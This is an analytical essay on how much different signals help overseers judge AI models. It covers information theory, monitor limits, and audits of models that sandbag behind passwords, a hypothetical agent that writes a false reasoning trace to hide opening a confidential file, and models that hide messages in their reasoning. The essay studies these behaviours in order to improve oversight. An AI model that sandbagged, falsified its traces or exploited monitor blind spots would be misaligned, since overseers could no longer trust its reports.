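In Mahran's example, a judge grades worked solutions. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 cases. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort these into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A second judge who also reads only the final answer adds nothing. An observer who reads only the reasoning can sort the cases into just two groups, but together with the judge can distinguish all 20.

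The criterion doesn't test whether a new distinction is relevant. Probe A in the release decision, the noisy copy of the behavioural test, divided the flagged models into two groups with the same share of bad models. That counts as a new distinction, but an overseer needs a monitor whose distinctions bear on the state. The theory also assumes that each observer's perception is exact, so it leaves out the benefit of averaging several noisy readings, which can make two noisy judges of the same thing better than one.

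The same reasoning limits what a clean result can prove. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, the model must represent them differently, but the model may still distinguish inputs that get the same score, because the probe can lose the difference when it reduces thousands of activations to one number. A probe can therefore prove that a distinction is absent only if it loses no information from the activations it reads, and then only for those activations. A clean result can still be good evidence if the overseer knows the probe's error rates, as with probe C.

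Mahran also considers a model that controls one of the channels an overseer reads, such as its reasoning trace. Suppose an AI agent opens a confidential file and writes in its trace that it opened a public one. If a log outside the agent's control records file names, it contradicts the trace. If the log records only that the agent opened a file, it is consistent with the false trace, and the overseer can't use it to detect the lie. In general, a model can use a channel it controls to hide a distinction only if no other channel reveals it.

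This limit holds only if the overseer checks that the channels agree and the other channels stay accurate whatever the model does to the one it controls. Studying the trace more closely doesn't help if a false trace would look as plausible as a true one. An independent log might help, and so might a probe, to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads.

### Models that underperform on purpose

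When a model hides an ability, it is hard to detect with black-box access. Mahran shows that if a strong model can tell apart every pair of prompts that a weaker model can, some way of responding would make its answers identical to the weaker model's. No evaluator could then distinguish the two by their behaviour. The proof shows only that such an imitation exists, not that a real model could find it.

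In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their true abilities in tests. A blue team had to find out which ones. The sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless a password was present. Cedar's password was a string of unused special symbols at the start of the input. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was a change in the indentation of the text that described its tools.

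The red team gave two of the honest models odd habits to provoke false alarms. The third was a copy of the small Llama, made to look larger with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. This is how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

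| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules rewarded figures above 90% for sandbaggers. After the first phase, the team considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model, and extra prompting raised its scores less than it did for some honest models.

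The activations contained a warning that the transcripts lacked. The team had trained probes on the difference between a model playing an honest character and one playing a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. Analysis after the game showed that its scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

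But the blue team didn't trust the probe signal. Double negatives made the probes fire on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high too, because the team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team had no reliable way to separate these false alarms from the real one, and it based most of its verdicts on prompting. The probes provided new information, but the team couldn't interpret it well enough to act on it.

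Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained a model on a single correct solution to a task, then looked for a sudden improvement. Cedar's scores jumped, which exposed it. This is consistent with Mahran's result, because fine-tuning changes the model, and an imitation that was perfect before may no longer be perfect afterwards. The method also raised some honest models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions. The team ran out of time to try it on Yew or on Oak's hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

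The most useful access in this game was therefore permission to change the model and watch what happened, which an interface could provide without revealing the weights. The game involved only five models and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers had learned from a model told to underperform, black-box methods caught one of the two and raised no false alarms.

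### Traces of fine-tuning

Internals can help most when an overseer doesn't know what to ask. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five positions, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences.

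These averages revealed the subject of the training. The researchers converted them into related words. They also scaled them up and added them to the model's activations, which made the model write text like its training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added its scaled-up averages and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

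An AI agent that had the activation results and could ask both models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 models. With no questions, it identified 82%. The best agent without the activation results identified 39%, using 50 questions. The black-box agents had to guess which subject to ask about, whereas the traces of training appeared even on text unrelated to that subject.

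Much of this advantage comes from the way researchers build such test models. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a subject all the time because every training example shares it. Adding one-tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and adding an equal amount left the agents unable to identify the subject reliably. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. In *Activation Oracles*, where ordinary conversations made up half the fine-tuning data, agents with activation results did only slightly better than black-box agents. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to what activations would reveal about a commercial model.

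The advantage of internal access also depends on how strong the black-box method it is compared with is. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of finding differences between pairs of models using only their answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed and grouped the descriptions into patterns. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were more active on one model's answers than on the other's. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were usually less tied to surface details. For example, the first method found that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the second found more of the punctuation marks that produce them.

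This doesn't refute Minder and colleagues, because neither method had access to the internals of the models under study. The sparse autoencoder analysed another model's activations as that model read the answers, so it could find only what was already in the text. An auditor can use an interpretability tool without white-box access, and simply reading the same text may work just as well.

Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared openly in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, and Kempf and colleagues thought access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it. *Activation Oracles* partly supports them. On models from the same collection, a verbalizer trained only on questions about system prompts identified the assumed gender 91% of the time with its best training setting, and 65% with the next best. But *Activation Oracles*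 used a question written to target this assumption, whereas the methods Kempf and colleagues tested had to find it without a question pointing to gender.

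## Why can a limited overseer gain nothing from a signal that holds the answer?

In the experiments with fictional biographies, verbalizers and a simple probe had difficulty extracting facts that the target model had learned. The theorems of Blackwell and Good don't account for this difficulty, because they assume an ideal overseer who works out every posterior without effort. Real overseers have limited computing power, skill and time, and any of these limits can make a signal worthless to them even when it contains the answer.

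### An encrypted record

Suppose every model in the release decision has a record in its weights stating whether the model is bad or fine. Each record is encrypted with its own secret 128-bit key and is long enough that only the right key turns it into readable text. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An overseer with unlimited computing power can try them all, read the record and always choose correctly, so its loss falls from 0.25 to 0.

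A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to do the same. If the cipher has no weakness, an overseer with that computer can't tell a bad model's record from a fine model's, or either from random noise, so its posteriors stay at 0.40 and 0.047 and its loss stays at 0.25.

Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference. At the prior of 0.1, the uncertainty about the state is 0.469 bits. The record removes all of it, whereas the behavioural test removes 0.091 bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful measure has to depend on the observer. They give the example of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Someone with the seed can reproduce every digit, but without it no efficient method can tell the string from coin tosses.

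Unlike the record, a key contains no information about the state, but an overseer who has both can reduce its loss to zero. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a secret number locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the probability of any secret number, so the standard calculation gives this information no value. But it reduces the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million, so the digits become valuable once the theory accounts for the computation needed to try them. Documents that explain how to interpret a model's activations could be valuable to an auditor in the same way.

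### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of prediction methods, which they call V. The class might contain all linear probes, or every program that finishes within a day. Each method f in the class gives a probability for each state, with or without a signal X. For a state Y, the *usable information* in X is:

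```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y)      = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y) that a method in V achieves without the signal
H_V(Y | X)  = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y given X) that a method in V achieves with it
```

The quantity −log₂ f(Y) is small when the method gave the true state a high probability. Usable information, also called V-information, is therefore how much the signal improves the best predictions that methods in V can make. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. For the encrypted record and a realistic V, it is close to zero.

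An overseer can be unable to use a fact even when it isn't encrypted. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with both values equally common. They have the same sign in fine models and opposite signs in bad ones. An overseer whose tools read one activation at a time learns nothing about whether a model is fine or bad, because each activation is positive half the time in both cases. But if someone first multiplies the two activations, the product is +1 for every fine model and −1 for every bad one. The same tools can then tell which kind of model it is from that single number, so usable information rises from 0 to 0.469 bits.

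Processing can't increase mutual information, a rule called the *data processing inequality*, so the two activations together held all 0.469 bits from the start. Processing creates usable information by doing work that the methods in V can't do. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from only their rules. By Shannon's measure, it gained little or no information, because the rules and the training method already determined the result.

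Usable information also depends on the direction of inference. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Similarly, an overseer can quickly run a model on a phrase and see how it responds, but may find it very hard to work back from a harmful behaviour to the phrase that triggers it.

### Ignoring a signal

Xu and colleagues require V to meet one condition, which they call *optional ignorance*. If a method in V can give some set of probabilities, V must also contain a method that gives those same probabilities whatever the signal is. The overseer can therefore always make the prediction it would have made without the signal. Its best average prediction with the signal is at least as good as without it, so usable information is never negative.

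The guarantee concerns averages. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the measure to single cases, where it can be negative. The behavioural test in the release decision has this effect whenever it is wrong:

| Case | Share of models | Probability given to the true state, before and after | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 6% | 0.10, then 0.40 | +2.00 |
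| Bad, not flagged | 4% | 0.10, then 0.047 | −1.09 |
| Fine, flagged | 9% | 0.90, then 0.60 | −0.58 |
| Fine, not flagged | 81% | 0.90, then 0.953 | +0.08 |

The average gain is 0.091 bits, but for 13% of models the overseer would have predicted better without the test. So a single audit in which extra evidence misled the auditors is a weak reason to withhold that evidence next time.

The overseer must also fit its method to the right data. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the cases used to choose the method come from the same distribution as the cases it will judge. Even then, a method fitted to too few cases can do poorly on new ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten rounds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the end, the usable information on new examples was at its lowest, although accuracy had slipped only slightly. The models gave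 right answers lower probability well before they began to choose wrong ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information shrinks as the number of examples grows and tends to be larger for a richer class of methods. An auditor with only a handful of known bad models may therefore do better with a simple probe than with a large network.

Not every overseer meets the condition of optional ignorance. If training can adjust all of a network's weights, the network can usually learn to ignore an input by setting the relevant weights to zero. A language model with frozen weights may be unable to ignore a tool's report in its prompt.

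### Where an AI monitor loses information

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI monitors that read another model's reasoning trace. The monitor has to predict some property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. For an ideal monitor, adding the activations to the trace never reduces accuracy and raises it by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the activations and the property once the prompt and the trace are known, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). If I is zero, the activations are redundant. Otherwise the bound is loose. For I = 0.02, it allows an improvement of up to 20 percentage points, but the actual gain may be zero.

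A practical monitor falls short of the ideal in two ways. The *information gap* is its error in predicting what the model will output after a given piece of reasoning. The *elicitation error* is its error in judging that output, even if it could see all of it. A monitor that misses a cheat in code it can see is making an elicitation error. More signals about what the code will be don't fix that, but more capacity or more time to think might.

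The information gap disappears if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result by Stickland and Korbak, who found that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to encode their reasoning. If so, many monitors would improve more from better judgement than from extra signals.

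### How hard is it to choose well?

The overseer with the encrypted record lacked a key, whereas the decision maker in Liu (2026), *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, lacks only computing time. The decision problem has small, fixed sets of states and actions, and the prior and payoffs are also fixed. A procedure produces the signal from the state and some random bits. The decision maker has a full description of this procedure, but no table of probabilities like the 60% and 10% in the behavioural test.

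Such a procedure is easy to run forward, but computing how probable a given signal is in each state can be very hard, because it may mean checking every setting of the random bits. With 300 random bits, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe.

Liu calls a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The results rest on standard conjectures about classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that tractable methods can solve. NP contains those whose "yes" answers are easy to check, such as whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. PP includes the problem of whether more than half of all assignments make the formula true. BPP contains the problems that tractable methods can solve reliably using random choices. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two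 sampling procedures have nearly identical outputs or outputs that barely overlap.

| Guarantee required, for every signal-generating procedure | Assumption | What a tractable method can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | P ≠ PP | Possible only if one action is best in every state |
| A given share of the best payoff after every signal | P ≠ NP | No more than a fixed action guarantees |
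| A given share of the best payoff on average | BPP ≠ SZK | No more than a fixed action guarantees |

The release decision shows how the first proof works, since neither of its actions is best in both states. One can turn any logical formula into a signal with only two possible values, such that a model's probability of being bad, given the signal, is 0.19 + 0.02z, where z is the share of assignments that make the formula true. This probability is above the threshold of 0.2 exactly when z is more than one half. An overseer that always chose correctly would therefore solve the "more than half" problem, which is as hard as any problem in PP.

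Exact optimality is a harsh standard, though, because choosing wrongly when the probability is between 0.19 and 0.21 adds at most 0.05 to the expected loss. The second result is more troubling because it holds even when such errors are allowed.

Liu states guarantees as shares of the best possible payoff and requires payoffs to be positive. Subtracting each loss from 5 puts the release decision in this form. Holding every model then yields at least 4 where the best action would yield 5, so an overseer can guarantee 80% without looking at any signal. If P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee even 81% after every signal. Randomisation raises the benchmark, since an overseer that holds with probability 0.8 and otherwise releases can expect 84%. Under a closely related assumption, signals are just as hard to exploit beyond that benchmark. The choice of 5 is arbitrary, and a different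 number would change the percentages without removing the obstacle.

This difficulty arises because the requirement must hold "after every signal". The proof uses signals that may be extremely rare, and a method that handled all other signals perfectly would still fail the requirement. An overseer might reasonably settle for doing well on average.

Releasing every model in the converted example yields 4.6 on average, which is 92% of the 5 that perfect knowledge would yield. If BPP ≠ SZK, no tractable method can guarantee a higher share of the best average payoff across all procedures, even if it is allowed to make random choices and sometimes fail. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but computer scientists widely believe it, and the security of several cryptosystems depends on problems in SZK. The reasoning is similar to that for the encrypted record. Suppose the signals for bad models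 come from one sampling procedure and those for fine models from another. A method that did well whenever the signals were informative would reveal whether the two procedures differ, which can be intractable to determine.

Signals with few possible values are easier to calibrate. An overseer can simulate many signals in each state, count how often each value appears, and act on the counts. By Liu's formula, about 98,000 simulated signals per state are enough for a yes-or-no signal in the converted example, if the overseer wants 99% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence. For a signal with a million values, the figure rises to about 13 billion. A probe that either fires or does not is therefore far easier to calibrate than a verbalizer's paragraph, which has far more possible values.

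Unlike Liu's decision maker, auditors seldom have a procedure that generates signals from bad and fine models on demand. They therefore need real models that they already know to be bad or fine, and the sandbagging game had only five.

These results are limited mainly because they concern the worst case over all signal-generating procedures. They don't show that activations, or any particular tool's reports, are hard to use. Many procedures have structure that makes the probabilities easy to work out, and tractability is a poor guide to how long a method takes on one input. Hard cases do exist in neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer could plant some behaviours that are provably infeasible to find, even with access to the weights. How often hard cases arise without being planted is an open question.

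### Attention as a cost

An overseer who can interpret every signal may still not have time to examine them all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates three requirements: the right cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. Wider access makes more cues available but may also make each one easier to miss.

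Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Economists have since built a theory of *rational inattention* on this idea. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow telephone line. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, people can learn anything they like about the state, but each bit has a price. They choose what to learn so as to maximise

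expected payoff − λ × (mutual information between action and state)

where λ is the price of a unit of information. The second term counts only information that affects the action, because paying for anything else would be a waste.

In this model of the release decision without the behavioural test, no signal is worth reading if the loss from reading each bit is above about 2.3, where 1 is the loss from holding a fine model. The overseer should then release every model unexamined. If both losses from a wrong decision were ten times as large, the limit would be 23. So an overseer who leaves available evidence unread isn't necessarily careless, and increasing the losses from wrong decisions may do more to get the evidence read than adding more of it.

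Halpern and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that each signal has a fixed cost. Suppose someone has to guess the result of a coin toss, with a prize of 1 for a right guess. Each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1 to read. The first signal raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so it is worth reading. Reading until one result leads by two signals raises the chance to 84%, but takes about three and a half signals on average, and the extra signals cost more than they gain. The person should read one and stop, whatever the remaining signals would have shown. Two people with slightly different initial beliefs can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same file. One becomes confident early and stops, while the other reads on and finds the contrary evidence. The effort of paying attention may also be one reason why auditing agents often underuse their tools.

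When attention is limited, a free signal can displace a better one. Suppose the overseer in the release decision has time to read one signal per model, and a new procedure tells it to read weak probe B instead of the behavioural test. In 10,000 models, the probe fires on 500 of the 1,000 bad ones and 1,800 of the 9,000 fine ones. When it fires, the probability that the model is bad is 0.217, just above the threshold, so the overseer holds the model. It mistakenly holds 1,800 fine models and releases 500 bad ones:

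(1,800 × 1 + 500 × 4) / 10,000 = 0.38

The loss has risen from 0.25 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 of an overseer with no signal. Probe B doesn't affect the loss when the overseer also has the test, but here it raises the loss because it replaces the test.

A rationally inattentive overseer would avoid this harm. It would keep reading the test if the two signals took equal effort, and would switch to the probe only if doing so saved effort worth at least 0.13. The harm arises when the overseer misjudges the probe, when someone else decides which signal it must read, or when it saves itself effort but leaves the people who depend on its decision worse off.

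*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies an adviser who wants the best decision and a reader who also cares about the effort of reading. If the decision involves a single issue, the adviser always does best to disclose everything. If it involves several, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by leaving out information about some of them, so that the reader pays attention to the rest. A companion paper, *Optimal Attention Management*, describes which disclosures such a reader would willingly read in full. The release decision has one issue, but a real audit may cover dangerous capabilities, security and hidden behaviours together. The argument for leaving things out assumes that the adviser shares the aims of those who rely on the audit, and a developer choosing what to show an auditor may not share them.

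### Why summaries, filters and probes can help

A summary, a filtered file and a probe's score are all garblings of the material behind them, so an ideal overseer would never prefer them to the original. A limited overseer often should. Suppose probe C, the one that rarely fires on fine models, reads the same internals that contain the encrypted record. These are the losses of an overseer who also has the behavioural test:

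| Further signal | Unlimited overseer | Limited overseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All the internals, as raw numbers | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probe C's result only | 0.2105 | 0.2105 |

The probe discards almost everything in the internals, including the record that settles the question, but the limited overseer couldn't have used that information anyway. Whoever built the probe had already done the hard work, using labelled examples and computing time that the overseer may not have. The probe's weights contain nothing about this particular model's state, but they make part of its internals readable.

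Filters save attention in the same way. Suppose the behavioural test's result is in one of ten documents, the other nine are irrelevant, and the overseer has time to open only one, chosen at random. It finds the result one time in ten, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.385. A filter that passes on only the document with the result reduces the loss to 0.25. A filter that always passed on an irrelevant document would raise it to 0.40.

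None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem. Rauh and colleagues point out that garbling a channel's input, unlike garbling its output, can make the channel better suited to a particular decision. A hurried or unskilled reading is a noisy channel between the evidence and the action. A summary changes that channel's input, so the overseer may end up better informed than if it had read the original badly.

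Simpler descriptions can also reveal patterns that a limited reader would otherwise miss. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn grid cells on or off. An unlimited observer can predict the grid by applying the rules to every cell, but a limited one does better to learn which shapes persist and how they move, even though the rules are only about individual cells. An overseer might learn more from a plan or a topic than from the thousands of activations that represent it.

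Reasoning traces can help for the same reason. In Anwar and colleagues' main model, the property of interest depends only on the prompt and the output, so a trace adds nothing for an ideal monitor that has both. They acknowledge that a real monitor may still extract the relevant fact more easily from the trace. For example, a stated plan to hard-code the expected answers is easier to judge than several hundred lines of code that do so.

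The benefit depends on what the summary leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that summarising a raw reasoning trace may remove the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was. The summary may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace doesn't support. An explanation written for users can be even less faithful to the trace, because its writer may put clarity or persuasion ahead of accuracy. An overseer may therefore find a summary useful for deciding whether the model's answer is correct, but a poor guide to whether the model doubted it.

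## How can extra information make an overseer's decisions worse?

An extra signal can leave an overseer worse off if the overseer misreads it and acts on it. If the overseer can't make sense of the signal and ignores it, it loses nothing by having it.

Suppose the overseer in the release decision runs the behavioural test and also buys a probe. The documentation gives the error rates of probe C, which fires on 50% of bad models and 5% of fine ones. But the overseer has really bought probe B, which fires on 50% and 20%. Among 10,000 models, 1,000 of them bad, the results are as follows:

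| Test | Probe | Bad / fine | Correct P(bad) | Overseer's P(bad) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Fires | 300 / 180 | 0.625 | 0.870 | Hold |
| Flagged | Does not fire | 300 / 720 | 0.294 | 0.260 | Hold |
| Not flagged | Fires | 200 / 1,620 | 0.110 | 0.331 | Hold |
| Not flagged | Does not fire | 200 / 6,480 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Release |

With the test alone, the overseer would hold the flagged models and release the rest. The probe therefore changes its decision only for the 1,820 unflagged models on which it fires. Holding them stops 200 bad models, which saves 800 units of loss, but it also wastes 1,620 fine ones. The expected loss per model is now

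(180 + 720 + 1,620 + 200 × 4) / 10,000 = 0.332

The loss has risen from 0.25 to 0.332, but the overseer believes it has fallen to 0.2105, the loss with a real probe C. The overseer uses the same wrong error rates to choose its actions and to predict their results, so it wrongly forecasts that the probe will help. Good's theorem guarantees only that a free signal won't raise the loss an overseer *expects*, which equals the true loss only if the overseer's probabilities are right.

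Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, splits the true value of a signal into three parts:

```
value of a signal = its value to someone who reads it correctly
                  + the extra loss, without the signal, from a mistaken prior
                  − the average extra loss, with the signal, from mistaken posteriors
```

For probe B these are 0, 0 and 0.082. Because a signal's value depends on the overseer's prior, it can be worth more to a badly informed overseer than to a well-informed one. An overseer that wrongly thinks 30% of models are bad would, without the behavioural test, hold every model and lose 0.90. With the test, its probability that an unflagged model is bad falls to 0.16, so it releases the unflagged models and loses 0.25. The test is worth 0.65 to this overseer, compared with 0.15 to one with the correct prior.

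Braghieri gives the example of a British driver looking for the entrance to a German car park. In 80% of car parks the entrance is on the right, but she assumes it is usually on the left, so without signs she would choose correctly 20% of the time. Signs raise this to 100% if she reads German, but lower it to zero if she thinks "Ausfahrt" (exit) means entrance.

*Meaningful Information* (Braghieri, 2026) also extends mutual information to people who misread signals, and the result can be negative. Probe B adds 0.023 bits to what the test provides if the overseer reads it correctly, but it takes away 0.026 bits if the overseer reads it as probe C, because the overseer's predictions are then worse on average than with the test alone. In three empirical applications, Braghieri found that a measure of this kind can differ sharply from the standard ones.

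### Overreaction and underreaction

When probe B fires on an unflagged model, the overseer overreacts, raising the probability that the model is bad from 0.047 to 0.331 instead of 0.110. The opposite mistake is underreaction, where beliefs move too little from the prior. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) compares the two mistakes in a small example where a good state and a bad state are equally likely. A safe action yields 0 in both states, and a risky action yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. The risky action is worth taking if the probability of the good state is above 3/5.

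Suppose one result of a signal rules out the good state, and the other raises the good state's correct probability to 9/16. Since 9/16 is below the 3/5 needed to justify the risky action, someone who reads the signal correctly always takes the safe action and earns 0. An overreacting agent that reads 9/16 as 5/8 takes the risky action after the favourable result, expecting to earn 1.25 but losing 1.875 on average. The favourable result occurs eight times in nine, so the agent's average across both results is about −1.67, which is worse than it would have done without the signal.

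Suppose an agent moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. It sees a signal with three equally likely results, whose correct posteriors are 0, 5/8 and 7/8. The agent reads these as 1/4, 9/16 and 11/16, so it takes the risky action only after the last one. This earns 13.75 one time in three, or about 4.58 on average. An agent that updated fully would also take the risky action at 5/8 and earn 5 on average.

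If a coarser signal merges the two favourable results, its correct posteriors are 0 and 3/4. The agent reads 3/4 as 5/8, which is high enough to act on, and it earns 7.5 two times in three, or 5 on average. The underreacting agent therefore does better with less detail, because the finer signal splits a result the agent would have acted on into a stronger one and one that seems too weak to act on.

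Even so, 4.58 is well above the 0 that the agent would earn with no signal. In *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty* (1997), Morris and Shin studied people who know the prior but not a signal's true error rates. They showed that such a signal can have negative value, and found the exact condition under which it never does. Their work and Braghieri's imply that underreacting to a signal is never worse than having no signal.

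If an agent's belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior, switching from the action it would take on the prior alone does not make its decision worse in expectation. The new action's expected advantage over the original one changes linearly as the belief moves from the prior to the correct posterior. That advantage is zero or less at the prior, where the original action is best, and zero or more at the agent's belief, where it chooses to switch. The correct posterior is further along the same line, so the advantage is zero or more there too.

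Braghieri analyzes the case of two states and a signal with two results. If the agent doesn't treat the signal as noise, the signal is harmless in every decision only if the agent knows which result points to which state and neither of its posteriors is more extreme than the correct one. If the agent reads the results the wrong way round and its prior is not too far off, the signal doesn't help in any decision.

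In the release decision, too, trusting the probe too little does less harm than trusting it too much. Suppose the documentation is wrong in the other direction, so that the overseer has probe C but reads it as probe B. When the probe fires on an unflagged model, the overseer puts the probability that the model is bad at 0.110 and releases it. The overseer's loss stays at 0.25, although a correct reading would have reduced it to 0.2105. The missed improvement of 0.0395 is smaller than the 0.082 that trusting the probe too much adds to the loss.

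### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer asks which ways of forming beliefs always reward better information. He concentrates on agents that distort beliefs in a fixed way, meaning that the belief they reach depends only on the correct posterior. If such an agent reads 9/16 as 5/8 once, it does so whatever signal produced the 9/16. Whitmeyer judges the agent's decisions by the correct probabilities and proves that, among these rules, only Bayes' rule has both of these properties:

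- In every decision, the agent does at least as well with a signal as with any garbling of it.
- Whenever one signal ranks strictly above another, the agent does strictly better with it in at least one decision.

A few other rules have only the first property. With two states, an agent can read moderate posteriors correctly but keep its beliefs between a fixed floor and ceiling, for example by treating everything below 5% as 5%. With three or more states, the only alternative that avoids jumps as the correct posterior changes is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

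For agents that keep their prior after an uninformative signal, Whitmeyer sketches another proof based on the two examples. It rules out overreaction because an agent that overreacts can be worse off with information than without it. An agent that underreacts has the problem shown by the three-result signal unless it forms the same belief for a whole range of correct posteriors. But then it cannot use finer distinctions within that range, so it lacks the second property.

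Every fixed distortion makes better information harmful in some decision, except for the few rules that keep the first property. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also doesn't cover the overseer with the wrong documentation, because that overseer reads the behavioural test correctly and misreads only the probe. That mistake fits Morris and Shin's setting better, since the overseer is wrong about one signal's error rates. Whitmeyer does extend the theorem to some rules that treat different signals differently, and constructs another rule, besides Bayes' rule, that has both properties.

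### Correct probabilities and a fixed rule

Extra information can also worsen the decisions of an overseer that gets every probability right, if the overseer isn't free to choose the best action. Suppose a company policy requires the overseer to hold any model with more than a 10% chance of being bad. This threshold would be right if releasing a bad model were nine times as bad as holding a fine one, but here releasing one is only four times as bad.

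With the behavioural test alone, the policy does no harm, because 0.40 is above both 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.047 is below both. Suppose the overseer now adds probe B and reads it correctly. An unflagged model on which the probe fires has a 0.110 chance of being bad, which is above 0.1, so the overseer must hold it. The decisions are then the same as with the wrong documentation, and the loss is again 0.332.

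Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, found exactly when this can happen. They consider a fixed rule that chooses an action from the correct posterior b, and write r(b) for the expected loss of that action. Data that rank higher in the Blackwell order never increase the average loss if and only if r is *concave*. This means that r at the average of two posteriors is always at least as high as the average of r at each of them. For the release decision:

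```
best rule:        r(b) = 4b  if b ≤ 0.2,   1 − b  otherwise
company policy:   r(b) = 4b  if b ≤ 0.1,   1 − b  otherwise
```

The best rule's loss is concave, rising to 0.8 and then falling. The policy's loss isn't concave, because it jumps from 0.4 to almost 0.9 just above b = 0.1. Before the probe, unflagged models have b = 0.047 and an average loss of 0.188. The probe splits them into two groups, one with b = 0.030 and one with b = 0.110, which is above the jump, and their average loss rises to 0.285.

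More information always splits posteriors in this way, and each original posterior is the average of the ones that replace it. If r is concave, splitting can't raise the average loss. Iqbal and Rainforth show how to construct a signal that does raise it when r isn't concave, by choosing which posterior to split. Many other signals may still help. For example, probe C reduces the loss to 0.2105 under the same company policy.

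Iqbal and Rainforth also divide the loss under any fixed rule into two parts. One is the loss that an ideal decision maker would have with the same data. The other, the *incompatibility cost*, is the extra loss that arises because the rule doesn't always choose the best action. Here are the two parts for an overseer that has the behavioural test:

| Further signal and how the overseer uses it | Ideal loss | Incompatibility cost | Total |
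|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probe B, correctly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probe B, read as C or under the 10% policy | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.332 |
| Probe C, correctly | 0.2105 | 0 | 0.2105 |
| Probe C, read as B | 0.2105 | 0.0395 | 0.25 |

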